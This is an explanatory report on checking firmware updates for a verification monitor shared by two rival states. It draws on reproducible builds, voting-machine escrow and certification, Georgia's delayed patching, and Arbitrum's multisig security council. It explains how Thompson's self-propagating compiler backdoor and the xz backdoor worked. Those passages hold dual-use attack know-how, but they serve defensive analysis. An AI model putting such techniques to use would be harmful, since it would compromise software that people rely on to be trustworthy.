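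Signatures also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) states that users benefit only when independent verifiers rebuild the software and an installer warns about or blocks whatever fails. Few such verifiers exist. In June, Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that coordinates this work across free software, described a demonstration of the missing installer check. It configures a computer running Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to install a package only if enough independent rebuilders have reproduced it.

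### A and B build the same firmware

The monitor can enforce the rule itself, because its bootloader already requires signatures from both states. An update would go as follows.

1. A and B agree on the source code and identify it by a hash. They do the same for the compiler, the libraries and the build script, and they fix the date and folder name.
2. Each state builds the firmware at home, on its own machines and without a network connection.
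3. They exchange the hashes of their binaries.
4. If the hashes match, each state signs the update's manifest.
5. If the hashes differ, neither signs, and engineers from both sides compare the two binaries until they find the cause.

A never has to enter B's build room. If B's engineers add a hidden rule after the review, A's own build will lack it and the hashes will differ. B could copy A's hash instead of building the firmware, but it would give up only its own protection. Copying is a bigger risk with additional signers from neutral states, because their signatures add no assurance unless they build the firmware themselves. To prevent copying, each signer could first send a hash of its result combined with a random number, then reveal both only after everyone has committed.

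This step also leaves little room for stalling. B could falsely claim that its build gave a different hash, but any third party with the source code and the agreed tools can repeat the build and check the claim. A state that wants to delay could do so more easily by prolonging its review of the source code, where no such test exists.

The states must still establish that the monitor runs the binary they signed. Some processors hash the code they load and sign the result with a key built into the chip, which is called remote attestation. The enclaves that Wilde and colleagues studied work this way, so users can learn the hash of the running code. But users can't connect that hash to the source code unless someone can reproduce it from that source. One developer told the researchers that reproducibility was "not a feature. It's an assumption." Ten of the twelve developers they interviewed either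 did not prioritise reproducibility or did not consider it.

Rebuilding firmware also gets harder over a device's twenty years of service, because old tools disappear. According to the July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid catalogue had confirmed as reproducible when it published them between 2018 and 2026. They could still build 83 per cent, and 94 per cent of those came out identical, so about 78 per cent passed overall. Missing components caused most of the failures. A and B would each need to store a complete copy of every tool and library, and occasionally repeat an old build to check that the copy still works.

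### How much software passes

Debian supplies the best figures for a large system. Since 9 May 2026 it has blocked new packages that nobody can reproduce from entering its next release, and existing packages that stop being reproducible, as Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced. Gevers (2026), in *Re*, a follow-up message, added that maintainers may apply for exceptions. Gevers also separated two measurements that people often confuse:

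- A stress test builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. In the coming release, Reproducible Builds counts 36,485 packages that pass on ordinary PC processors, or 95.4 per cent.
- A rebuild test recreates the recorded conditions of the original build and compares the result with the package that users receive. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* put the pass rate above 98 per cent in May 2026 for every type of processor.

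A and B need the rebuild test, since they can agree on the conditions. The stress test is useful earlier, to find hidden ways the output depends on the builder's machine. Debian got this far only after years of work, and its developers have catalogued 431 kinds of problem. Software does much worse when its developers have made no such effort. In a study of 12,180 popular Python releases, also summarised in the July report, two automatic rebuilding tools produced files identical to the published ones in only 15 and 19 per cent of their rebuilds.

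Reproducibility results for firmware have recently become very good. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* tests coreboot, open-source firmware that starts computers. On 9 November 2026, all 151 images were identical across two builds. The builds used different time zones, languages and kernel versions, but the same compiler, processor type and file system, so the result is weaker than matching builds by two unrelated parties.

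OpenWrt, which replaces the original firmware on home routers, took longer. In July 2026 one of its developers found that the build process signed images with a fake key that served no purpose. After he added an option to omit the signature, the images for one family of processors became fully reproducible (Spooren 2026, *Disabling fake signing of firmware images*). Gingerich (2026) wrote in *OpenWrt is reproducible! How we got there and what we learned*, for an October conference, that the whole system had been reproducible for a few months. A public page now shows the results of independent rebuilds of OpenWrt images.

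The monitor's firmware would be far smaller than a router's, but all of it has to be reproducible. *Kettle* (2026) warns that one component that can't be reproduced breaks the guarantee for everything built with it.

### A compiler that adds its own code

Matching hashes show that two builders got the same result from the same source code and tools, but if both used the same compromised compiler, both binaries contain the same hidden code. Ken Thompson explained how to build such a compiler in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

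Thompson's target was the Unix program that checks passwords at login. The trick works because a C compiler is usually written in C, so each version compiles the next.

1. Thompson changed the compiler's source code so that the compiler recognised the login program and added a secret password to it. Anyone who read the login program would find nothing, but a reader of the compiler's source code would see the change.
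2. He then added another rule. When the compiler recognised its own source code, it inserted both rules into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this altered source code once and installed the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both rules from the source code.

From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean. But whenever someone compiled the compiler's clean source with the installed compiler, the new binary again contained both rules.

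An attacker could do the same to the monitor, with a compiler that recognises the counting program and adds White's rule about the third container on a Friday. A and B might both read every line of the firmware, build it on separate machines and sign matching hashes without finding the rule. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) notes that if independent builders all run the same compromised compiler, the malicious result can be reproducible. The danger is greater for a device built around an FPGA, as in Sandia's split design, because the software that produces the bitfile usually comes from the chip's maker, and outsiders generally can't read its source code.

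### Compiling the compiler twice

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a test for this attack and formally proved its logic in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The test needs the source code for the suspect compiler binary, X, and an unrelated compiler, T. In the simplest case, where X compiled itself, the test runs as follows.

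1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with X. The result should be X again, bit for bit. If it isn't, the tester has the wrong source code or settings and must correct them before going on.
2. Compile the same source code with T, and call the result Y. Y will not look like X, since T chooses different machine instructions, but it should behave as the source code describes.
3. Compile the same source code once more, this time with Y, and call the result Z.
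4. Compare Z with X.

If X is honest, X and Y are the same program in different instructions, so they must produce the same output from the same input. X compiled its source code into X in step 1, so Y must also compile that code into X, and Z equals X. If X contains Thompson's rules, Z lacks them because X took no part in making it, so the comparison fails.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

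- T contains no trap aimed at this particular compiler. It may have other faults, and may even be malicious in some unrelated way.
- T translates the source code correctly.
- The suspect compiler always gives the same output for the same input, so its own build must be reproducible.
- The computer, operating system and comparison program used for the test don't conceal the difference.

A trap written openly in the compiler's source code would pass the test, because X and Z would both contain it, so someone still has to read that code. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, the free compiler that most Linux systems use, and it exposed the one that was deliberately corrupted, a small Lisp compiler.

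The rivalry between A and B makes the assumption about T easier to satisfy, because each state can choose a compiler written in its own country without telling the other which one. To get past both tests, an attacker would have to put a suitable trap in both compilers, including one written in a state hostile to the attacker. The states would run the test only when they adopt a new compiler, not for routine updates built with the same one.

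### Starting from 357 bytes

*Bootstrappable builds* avoid the question by starting from a very small binary. The developers of Guix announced in 2023 that they could build their whole software collection from a 357-byte program. Written in hexadecimal, it fits on one page, and an expert can check it by hand. It only converts hexadecimal digits into a binary. The builder uses it to make a slightly better tool, which makes a simple assembler, which makes a compiler for a small part of C. After a few more compilers, the builder can compile an old version of GCC and then a modern one. Every tool after the first is built from source code that people can read.

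Bitcoin Core builds with Guix partly so that people can audit and reproduce the build tools "instead of blindly trusting binary downloads", according to its build instructions.

The chain still depends on an existing operating system and processor, and in Guix a larger ready-made program directs the early steps. The later compilers also have millions of lines of source code, which people can read in principle but nobody reads in full. A and B could shorten the chain by stopping at a small C compiler. Its output would run more slowly than GCC's, but that hardly matters in a device that counts containers. They could then run Wheeler's test on the small compiler as well, since the two methods fail in different ways.

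### The xz backdoor

Even with a perfect compiler, matching hashes show only that the binary came from the source code. White's Friday rule, written in plain C, would compile to the same binary in both capitals. The 2024 attack on xz exploited this limitation, and it showed that what counts as "source code" can be unclear.

xz is a free compression program that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021 and gradually became a trusted maintainer. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a backdoor in two pieces:

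- The harmful code was in the public repository, where programmers record every change, but in the form of compressed files for testing the program. Damaged files are normal in such a collection, and nobody can read them by eye.
- The instructions that extracted this code and added it to the binary were in a build script. They appeared only in the archive that the maintainers packaged for each release, not in the repository.

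The script acted only during builds of Debian or Red Hat-style packages for the most common type of PC and server processor. On systems where the remote login program loads part of xz, the holder of one particular private key could run commands without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins took about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then the two versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but few systems in everyday use.

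Reproducible building from the release archive would not have caught the backdoor, because every honest builder would have run the same script, obtained the same backdoored binary, and signed the same hash. A builder who started from the repository would have obtained a different binary, since the repository lacked the instructions that inserted the backdoor. But that mismatch might not have caused alarm, because release archives routinely contain generated files that the repository does not, and the attacker chose to hide the instructions where reviewers expected such differences.

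Researchers have begun to automate this comparison. VCAligner, a method described in the same July report, matches the contents of a released archive to the recorded change it came from. In a test on 2,984 popular Python packages, the usual approach of following version labels worked for about 85 per cent. Auditing the rest would have meant checking more than 10.3 million recorded changes, and VCAligner reduced that to under 65,000. Such a comparison could have pointed to the script in xz, but if Jia Tan had risked putting the script in the repository too, only a careful reader could have found it.

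For the monitor, A and B can adopt rules that close the gap between archive and repository. The agreed hash would cover the repository, and each side would generate any other files from it. The build would use only files that a person can read, and test data would stay on a separate machine not used for the build. These rules would have blocked both pieces of the xz backdoor, but they would not stop a patient contributor who hides a flaw in ordinary code.

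### Public logs of released firmware

Suppose B's spies steal A's private key. B can then sign a second version of the firmware with both keys and load it on the monitor between A's visits. The signatures are valid and the sequence number is higher, so the monitor accepts it. A knows only about the version both states approved.

A *public log* makes such a version hard to use in secret. It lists the hashes of all released versions. The operator can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. The monitor accepts an update only if it comes with proof that its hash is in the log. A watches the log, and if it lists a version that A's engineers did not build, A knows that someone has misused its key. Signed files may exist that are not in the log, but the monitor will reject them.

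The proof is short because the log stores its entries in a tree of hashes. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the *root*, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry belongs under the root, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the device recomputes the path up to the root. A log with 1,024 entries has ten levels, so with the usual 32-byte hashes the proof takes 320 bytes. The proof can accompany the update, so the monitor needs no network connection. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

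A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one for A to watch and one for the monitor. To prevent this, independent *witnesses* sign each new root, but only after checking that the log still contains everything it held when they last signed. The monitor then requires their signatures too, using the same kind of threshold as the blockchain councils. A and B could each run a full copy of the log and ask neutral states to act as witnesses. The hashes reveal nothing about the code, but they reveal how often the firmware changes. If every entry is dated, the parties can also use the log to settle any later dispute about when an update went out.

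Google runs a log of this kind for the system software of its Pixel phones. Each entry identifies one official version and gives a hash covering all of it. An owner can connect the phone to a computer, read out its hash and check that the log contains it. If an attacker obtained Google's signing key and made a special version for one person's phone, that version would either be missing from the log or be publicly visible in it. The phone itself does not refuse unlogged software, so the protection depends on people checking. Outsiders cannot rebuild the complete system because parts of it are closed source. A match with the log shows that the phone runs a version Google has publicly acknowledged, but not what that version does.

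*Decentralized Firmware Integrity Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Ethereum Blockchain* (Hossain and Altarawneh, 2026) describes a prototype for industrial equipment that uses a blockchain as the log. It stores firmware hashes on an Ethereum test network, where no single operator controls the record. The program that looks up the hashes needs a live connection to the network. A host is unlikely to allow such a connection from a monitor at a warhead store, so a version for treaty use would have to deliver the proof with the update.

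## American voting machines: escrowed source and slow patches

With reproducible builds, A and B each compile the firmware at home and compare hashes. American election rules use an older method, in which an accredited laboratory compiles the code once, with the manufacturer allowed to watch, and a public body stores the result as the reference copy. Elections are a useful comparison because rival parties depend on the same machines, and each has reason to suspect the officials who run them in places the other controls. A private manufacturer writes the code and doesn't publish it.

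The federal regulator is the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which Congress created in 2002. It approves voting systems that meet its standards, based on tests by laboratories it has accredited. Manufacturers take part voluntarily, and each state decides which systems to use.

### What goes into escrow

*Source escrow* means depositing source code with a third party, who opens it on agreed conditions. It suits a maker that won't hand its code to customers, and customers who worry that the maker will go out of business or quietly change the code. Under the EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0*, the laboratory must deliver a deposit to the commission's repository before the commission approves a system. The main items are:

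- the source code and its hashes
- the binary and the installation disks, with their hashes
- the build scripts, compiler settings and written instructions for repeating the build
- the disk of the computer that compiled the code, or its virtual machine
- tools with which officials can check that a machine in use still runs the approved software

According to the manual, this much detail is needed because voting systems often have to work for "well over a decade". Missing components caused most of the failures in attempts to rebuild old Android apps, and storing the build computer avoids that problem.

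Colorado has its own escrow law, *Colorado Statutes § 1-7-511 Election software*, which requires the manufacturer to deposit a copy of its software with the secretary of state, who oversees the state's elections, or with an independent agent the secretary has approved. The manufacturer must add every later change, and one of its officers must swear that the deposit matches the software in use. Another copy goes to a software library at NIST, and the public has no right to see the escrowed material.

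The escrow provisions in the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 21. Voting System Standards for Certification* (2024) list no conditions for opening the deposit, so it is unclear who may open it and when. They do require the source code to contain enough explanation for a competent programmer to maintain it "should it be removed from escrow for any reason", and they require everyone who handles the material to keep it confidential. Colorado can probably manage without such conditions, since the secretary approves the agent and a court could settle a dispute over access. The EAC holds the federal deposit itself, so no outside agent has to decide on access.

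Depositing source code in escrow does not show that the machines in polling places run that code. In Colorado a company officer swears that they do, but a dishonest company could swear falsely. The witnessed build is stronger evidence that the two match.

### A build with witnesses

The EAC's manual calls the procedure a *trusted build*. The laboratory does the build on its own premises or at another site it controls, and the manufacturer may observe.

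1. The laboratory finishes reviewing the source code and records a hash of each module.
2. It completely erases a computer, installs the build tools, hashes the result and copies the disk.
3. It checks that neither the source code nor the tools have changed, then compiles the code and hashes the binary.
4. It makes the installation disks and hashes those too.
5. It installs the binary on the system it is testing and records a hash of every voting file on every device.

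Because of the last step, the laboratory tests the same binary that goes into the repository. The manufacturer and the laboratory then sign a letter confirming, under penalty of law, that they followed the procedure.

An update takes less work. The laboratory fetches the old build computer's disk from storage, checks its hash, adds the changed files and compiles again. The *DVS D Suite 5.17S VSTL Report* (2025) covers an update to a system from Dominion, one of the main American manufacturers. The laboratory reviewed only the source code that had changed since the previous approval, made a trial build, checked it, and then made the trusted build.

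In Colorado, the secretary of state's staff or the laboratory, not the manufacturer, must install the software for the state's own tests from the trusted build. They must also compare the hashes with any published ones and resolve every mismatch before testing begins. In a 2018 definition, the Colorado Secretary of State treated the trusted build as the origin of the chain of custody for a machine's software. If officials lose track of who has handled a machine, they can reinstall from the original disks and start the chain again.

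All this depends on one laboratory, which the manufacturer chooses and hires. An observer can see that someone erased the computer and typed the right commands, but not whether the compiler adds code that isn't in the source, as Thompson's did. If A and B used this method for their monitor, observers from one state would have to sit in the other's build room, or both would have to travel to a third country. With reproducible building, neither state would have to send observers.

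### Minor, ordinary and emergency changes

The EAC's manual divides changes to an approved system into three classes.

| Class | What qualifies | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor change | Doesn't touch vote counting, accuracy or the overall configuration, and doesn't harm security | The laboratory endorses it, then the EAC approves it | Under about 100 hours of laboratory work |
| Modification | Other changes to hardware or software that don't add or remove components | The EAC, after the laboratory tests the changed parts and whatever they affect | No deadline, but testing that lasts over 18 months without a report sends the system back to its maker |
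| Emergency waiver | The system can't be used in an imminent federal election without the change | The EAC, if the maker and the state's chief election official both ask | Request at least five days before the election, answer within five business days |

The manufacturer proposes classifying a change as minor, the laboratory can reclassify it as a modification, and the EAC makes the final decision. Security patches can qualify as minor changes. A manufacturer that installs a change without approval risks losing approval for the whole system.

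A waiver lapses 60 days after the election and does not replace approval. The manufacturer must submit the change for ordinary testing at once and report any failures. The EAC's refusal to grant a waiver is final. A state may ask as late as the Thursday before a Tuesday election, but the EAC may answer as late as the following Thursday, two days after the vote.

The waiver is also poorly suited to security fixes, because it is meant for machines that would otherwise be unusable. A machine with a known flaw can still record votes, so its maker would struggle to show that the state can't hold the election without the patch.

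Colorado reviews changes separately. The secretary of state approves a modification only if tests show that it doesn't harm the system's functions, security, privacy or handling of ballots. The secretary can also allow a system that has not yet passed to be used for up to a year, and can withdraw that permission at any time. Counties may rent such a system but not buy it.

### Twelve weeks with an ImageCast X

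Voters make their choices on the ImageCast X, a touchscreen tablet from Dominion. It prints a paper ballot with the choices in words and in a QR code. In Georgia, the scanners that count the ballots read only the QR code.

Voters had been suing Georgia over its election technology since 2017, and in September 2020 the court gave them access to one tablet and one scanner. With that access, Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about twelve person-weeks attacking the equipment. They found flaws in almost every part that an attacker could reach.

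The worst flaw concerned the file that lists the contests on the ballot. Before each election, county workers copy this file from a central computer to every tablet by USB stick. A doctored file could install the attacker's code with full control of the tablet, so one break-in at a county office could infect every tablet in the county. The attacker's code could then change only the QR code, which voters can't read, or both the QR code and the printed words. An audit of the printed words could catch a change to the QR code alone, but not a change to both. When Halderman's students secretly altered printed ballots in a mock election, only about 6 per cent of voters reported it.

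The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed the findings. CISA's *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X*, an advisory from June 2022, lists nine flaws. Three of them bear directly on updates:

- The tablet didn't check an application's signature against a trusted key, so it could accept code that Dominion had not signed.
- The tablet reported the hashes of its own software. Malicious code could make it display the right ones.
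- Dominion's procedure for a small earlier update could leave the tablet open to anyone who attached a keyboard. Georgia had installed that update. Huawei's patch for its broadband equipment had likewise weakened the product it repaired.

CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election. It noted that an attacker would need physical access to a tablet, access to the central computer, or a chance to alter files before they reached the tablets. It still recommended reducing the risks "as soon as possible".

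Accredited laboratories had repeatedly tested the ImageCast X, and the EAC had approved it. According to Halderman, the EAC held that none of the flaws broke its requirements, so a machine could have them and still be approved. The current manual does require laboratories to try to break into new systems, but such a test "must not be open ended", a limit Halderman and Springall did not have.

### Twenty months to an approved fix

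The researchers filed their report on 1 July 2021, under seal. The court told the parties to share it with Dominion that December and let the researchers take it to CISA in February 2022. Dominion wrote a new version, Democracy Suite 5.17, which entered federal testing in October 2022. The EAC approved it on 16 March 2023.

Testing and approval took about five of the twenty months. For the first five months, the manufacturer had not officially received the report. Secrecy kept the details from attackers but also delayed the repair. Two treaty states that restrict who may learn of a flaw would face the same delay.

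The researchers who had found the flaws couldn't tell whether the repair worked because they had no access to version 5.17. As far as Halderman knew, CISA had no access either. The source code was in escrow, but that gave the researchers no way to check the fix.

### Georgia decides to wait

Georgia uses the ImageCast X for nearly all in-person voting. In May 2023, two months after the approval, the Georgia Secretary of State (2023) announced that the state would move to version 5.17 only after the 2024 elections. The update would require a new acceptance test for each of nearly 45,000 pieces of equipment and take tens of thousands of hours. No jurisdiction had yet used the new version in an election. Brad Raffensperger, then the secretary, said a faster move would be irresponsible.

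Georgia officials gave further reasons for their timetable in June, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia officials defend timetable for election software update* (2023). The new version didn't work with the tablets poll workers used to check in voters, and counties might have to replace their central computers. A few Ohio counties were due to try the software that August, but one had already decided to return to the old version because of the check-in tablets. Georgia wanted its own trial in November's local elections, which left too little time before the presidential primary in March. The Washington Examiner's *Election security at center of voting software debate following recommendations to update* reported that five counties would take part in Georgia's trial.

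In the meantime, the state promised a "health check" in every county, including a comparison of hashes to confirm that nobody had changed the software. It also relied on the *Independent Technical Review* (2022), which Dominion had commissioned from MITRE, a research organisation. The review judged the attacks impractical, assuming that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment.

Halderman replied that announcing the delay gave attackers almost 18 months' notice of which flaws to exploit. At best, comparing hashes would confirm that the machines still ran the vulnerable version, and malicious code could fake the comparison because the tablet itself reported the hash. MITRE's assumption had already proved false. In early 2021, insiders in at least one Georgia county had let outsiders copy the election software over several weeks, and the copies had spread widely. MITRE had not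 had the equipment or software to test. More than 25 security experts asked it to withdraw the review.

Georgia's practical reasons explain why it would have been hard to finish the update before March 2024. Officials knew of faults that would have disrupted voting, while the attacks remained hypothetical. But these reasons don't explain why the machines still lacked the update after the presidential election.

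### The same software in 2026

By August 2026 Georgia had still not installed version 5.17 statewide (Groves, 2026, *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system*). In 2025 the secretary's office offered lawmakers a $15 million patch as a cheaper alternative to removing the QR codes, which would have cost an estimated $66 million. The legislature funded neither. In 2026 the office didn't request money and the legislature provided none.

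That summer Max Springer, a researcher at Princeton, exploited another flaw that version 5.17 was meant to fix. This flaw is in Dominion's ballot scanners, not the ImageCast X, and lets someone link ballots to voters. Officials had known about it since 2022 and had mostly dismissed it as too complicated to exploit. Using AI to search public records, Springer worked out with fair certainty how more than 2,200 people had voted in two counties. The state told counties to remove some of the data from public view. A flaw that seems impractical to exploit when officials postpone a patch may become practical in the years before the patch arrives.

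The State Election Board, which is separate from the secretary's office, reversed its position on the update. In June 2023 it rejected a petition to speed up the update (Georgia Recorder, 2023), but in autumn 2026 it voted to require the update before the November elections. Carolyn Roddy, who proposed the measure, objected to voting on "machines that we know have known vulnerabilities", according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia election board approves push for voting machine updates before midterms* (2026).

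The manufacturer, now called Liberty, had offered the security update for free, although technicians would still have to install it. The update had become part of a dispute over who could inspect the machines, and the resolution also required the secretary to copy the machines' hard drives and give the copies to the board and to federal agencies, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026).

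The secretary's office had told the board in August that an update before the midterms was impossible, partly because workers were already preparing the ballots. After the vote, the board's director asked the federal government to intervene, less than two weeks before early voting began. In Groves (2026), *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*, the board's only Democrat calls the appeal a bad-faith attempt to prepare a challenge to the results, and a spokesman for the secretary accuses the board of "trying to cause chaos at the 11th hour". Investigators have found no evidence that anyone tampered with the machines in an election.

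Georgia may never install the update. According to Groves (2026), in *Georgia midterms will decide who OKs how people vote*, lawmakers expect a new voting system before the 2028 presidential election, and the secretary of state elected in November will have to approve it.

### Rivals without a regulator

Some of Georgia's reasons for waiting wouldn't apply to a treaty. A and B might have a few dozen monitors to update instead of Georgia's 45,000 machines, and no election calendar to work around. But Georgia also had paper ballots, and officials cited audits of them as evidence that the old software counted correctly. The monitor at B's door leaves no such record, so if a flaw let containers pass uncounted, A couldn't do a recount.

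The gap between approval and installation would carry over to shared verification devices. The EAC's approval allowed Georgia to install version 5.17 but didn't require it to. Halderman proposed withdrawing approval from vulnerable versions once a fix exists. In January 2026 the EAC added a procedure for withdrawing approval, but its *NOC 26 01 EOL Certification Review* (2026) applies the procedure to retired, unsupported systems, so it wouldn't cover a flawed version still in use.

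A treaty could set an expiry date for the old version, but the penalty would have to fall on the state causing the delay. If the monitor stopped counting on that date, B could delay the update and then move containers unobserved. Requiring B to keep the door shut until the new version was running would be safer. The rule would have to work differently if A caused the delay, because A could otherwise close B's store by doing nothing.

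A and B would also have no one to decide which changes are minor. The EAC can overrule a manufacturer that plays down a change, but B has no reason to accept A's judgement that a new version doesn't affect the count. The two states would need a test that leaves little to judgement, such as a list of files that a minor change may alter. The reproducible build would then show whether anything else in the binary had changed. Even a small change could still hide White's Friday rule. Urgent fixes would be even harder to agree on, because the two rivals have no regulator who can grant a waiver as the EAC does.

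Escrow would serve a narrower purpose than in Colorado, because A and B would both read the source code and neither would need a third party to hold it. A third copy would help if they later disagreed about which version they had approved, and it would preserve the old build tools if one state lost its own or denied having them. If both states recorded the hash of the whole deposit when they handed it over, the escrow agent couldn't alter it unnoticed.

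A and B would still need to agree on who hosts the escrow agent. Colorado's secretary of state can approve an agent because both the manufacturer and the agent are subject to state law. An agent in A, B or a third country would be exposed to pressure from the government there. An international body such as the IAEA, which took part in the initial design of the AVNG, would be a more natural choice, though its staff and buildings are also within some state's reach.

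The states could limit what a compromised agent can do by encrypting the deposit and splitting the key into three shares, held by A, B and the agent, with any two enough to open it. This would stop the agent from reading the code alone and either state from blocking access alone. But A and the agent could open the deposit without B, so the treaty would have to list the occasions for opening it, which Colorado's rule does not do.

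## Blockchain security councils: updates signed by several parties

Many blockchain networks require a set number of key holders to approve changes to the network's code together, much like the rule for the split escrow key. A blockchain is a record of transactions kept jointly by many computers with different owners. Programs on it, called smart contracts, hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Anyone who could rewrite a smart contract alone could take its money, but if nobody could rewrite it, its flaws could not be fixed before a thief found them.

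Shared control protects users only if the threshold is high enough. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) describes dYdX, a trading network with a 3-of-5 rule, where three dishonest signers could change all the code at once. Networks also want to be able to react quickly. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) estimate that technical exploits have caused about $10 billion in losses since 2016 that emergency action might have limited. They cite a scan of 166 networks, of which 16 could already freeze users' money and another 19 could have added that ability with small changes.

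### Arbitrum's twelve signers

Arbitrum One processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Holders of its token, ARB, vote on how to run it and are collectively called the Arbitrum DAO. The DAO shares control of the code with a 12-member Security Council. Each member has a private key, and the contracts accept the council's orders only if they carry enough valid signatures.

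*The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires nine of the Security Council's 12 members to sign every upgrade the council makes. The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, screens candidates, and token holders then elect six members at a time. A rule change that took effect on 31 August 2026 made elections annual, so each member now serves two years. In October 2025 the members included independent engineers and staff of the security firms Certora and OpenZeppelin. The foundation's *Security Council Members* lists members' duties, which include keeping the key on a device used for nothing else, staying reachable and taking part in drills. They earn $5,000 a month in ARB.

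Under a 9-of-12 rule, four refusals block an upgrade. The constitution recommends that no more than three members come from one organisation or group, so that no group can "control or even veto" a vote. A group with three seats still needs only one more member to block an upgrade.

### Seventeen days for an ordinary upgrade

An ordinary upgrade that the council proposes goes through these steps:

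1. Nine members sign it.
2. The upgrade waits eight days on Arbitrum, where anyone can read it.
3. A message carries the decision to Ethereum. Arbitrum allows at least six days and eight hours for anyone to dispute such a message.
4. The upgrade waits three more days on Ethereum. After that, anyone can trigger it.

The minimum is therefore 17 days and eight hours. Token holders can also propose upgrades, but they must first debate and vote, and under the constitution their whole procedure takes at least 42 days.

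A delay before an approved update takes effect gives users who dislike the change time to withdraw their money. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) recommends at least 30 days. Two states sharing a monitor have no money to withdraw, but a delay would still give outsiders time to catch mistakes. For example, in a forum discussion of a proposal to release frozen funds, a reader decoded the transaction up for approval and found that the amount differed slightly from the one in the proposal's text.

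### The same nine signatures, without the wait

In an emergency, the council can install any code immediately but must publish a report afterwards. The constitution limits this power to a "true security emergency", such as a critical flaw, but the contracts can't check whether one exists. Nine members decide that, and the same nine could choose the ordinary route instead.

ChainSecurity's *Security Council AIP*, an audit of a proposed rule change, reports that routine upgrades then needed seven signatures, while emergency upgrades, which skip the delay, needed nine. Raising the routine threshold to nine made routine upgrades harder to force through, but it also removed the need for two extra signatures to skip the delay.

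The token holders can vote to curb the council or abolish it. However, according to L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One*, a page from a group that monitors such networks, nine members could cancel the vote's result during the waiting period or install other code before the result took effect. The token holders' authority over the council therefore depends on at least four members refusing to take part.

### What the public knew in September 2024

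On 18 September 2024 the Arbitrum Foundation told the council about two flaws in Stylus, a feature that lets developers write smart contracts in more programming languages. One let an attacker crash every computer running the network with a specially written program. The other made storing data almost free, so an attacker could have flooded the network with it. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* gives the sequence:

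| Date | What the council did | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September | Members went on call | Nothing |
| 21 September, morning | Members received the source code and an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits | Nothing |
| 21 September, evening, to 22 September | Members checked the upgrade and signed it one by one | Nothing until the second evening |
| 22 September, evening | The council had enough signatures but chose to wait | A new version was available. Operators got the binary without the source code, and nobody mentioned security |
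| 23 September | The council waited | The upgrade was a security patch, with no details |
| 25 September | The council carried out the upgrade | The source code and an explanation followed |

The process took seven days, but reviewing and signing took only about a day and a half. The council left most of the last three days for operators to install the new version, since the upgrade could otherwise have disrupted service.

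During those days, operators ran a binary that they could not rebuild or check. An attacker could have compared it with the old binary to find the flaws. In case that happened, the council had prepared a second emergency action that would have paused all Stylus programs and left the rest of the network running, but the council never needed to use it.

This secrecy worked because the 12 members had little reason to exploit the flaws themselves. A and B could also keep a flaw in their monitor from outsiders, but not from each other, because both have to read the correction before they sign it. Each state would see from the source code exactly where the old version was weak, and the host might gain from exploiting that weakness before the new version was running.

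Smaller changes have gone faster. According to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), the foundation alerted council members at 12:23 p.m. Eastern time on 13 October 2025, 11 of the 12 joined a call, and a fix that changed one setting was in place at 2:30 p.m. There was no outside audit, but members verified the transaction independently.

In May 2026, Arbitrum's Security Council took about 66 hours to complete an upgrade that blocked a single harmful message. Anyone could have sent the message, which would have cut the link through which token holders' decisions reach Ethereum. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the message would have waited seven days in a queue where the council could stop it, and that the council could have restored the link. The members therefore had time to discuss the upgrade. Once the transaction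 was ready, they signed and executed it within 40 minutes. They left the proper repair for a later upgrade. Two hostile reviewers could probably agree on such a narrow stopgap sooner than on a rewritten program, because they would have less to read.

### When the emergency is a theft

Because the council can install any code, it can do anything that code can do, and in April 2026 it used this power to recover stolen money. Thieves had taken $292 million from Kelp DAO, a financial service, and about $71 million of it was on Arbitrum, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The council temporarily changed a contract so that it could send an order in the thieves' name, moved the money to a frozen address, and restored the old code, all in one step. The Arbitrum Foundation's report of 21 April, *Security Council Emergency Action*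 (2026), drew thanks on the forum, but several readers objected that the council had no published criteria for using this power.

The council did the same after thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance that October. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) dates the breach to 20:05 UTC on 29 October. The council froze part of the money about four hours later, judging by the time in 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Binance expected to need about 49 days to recover it by the ordinary route.

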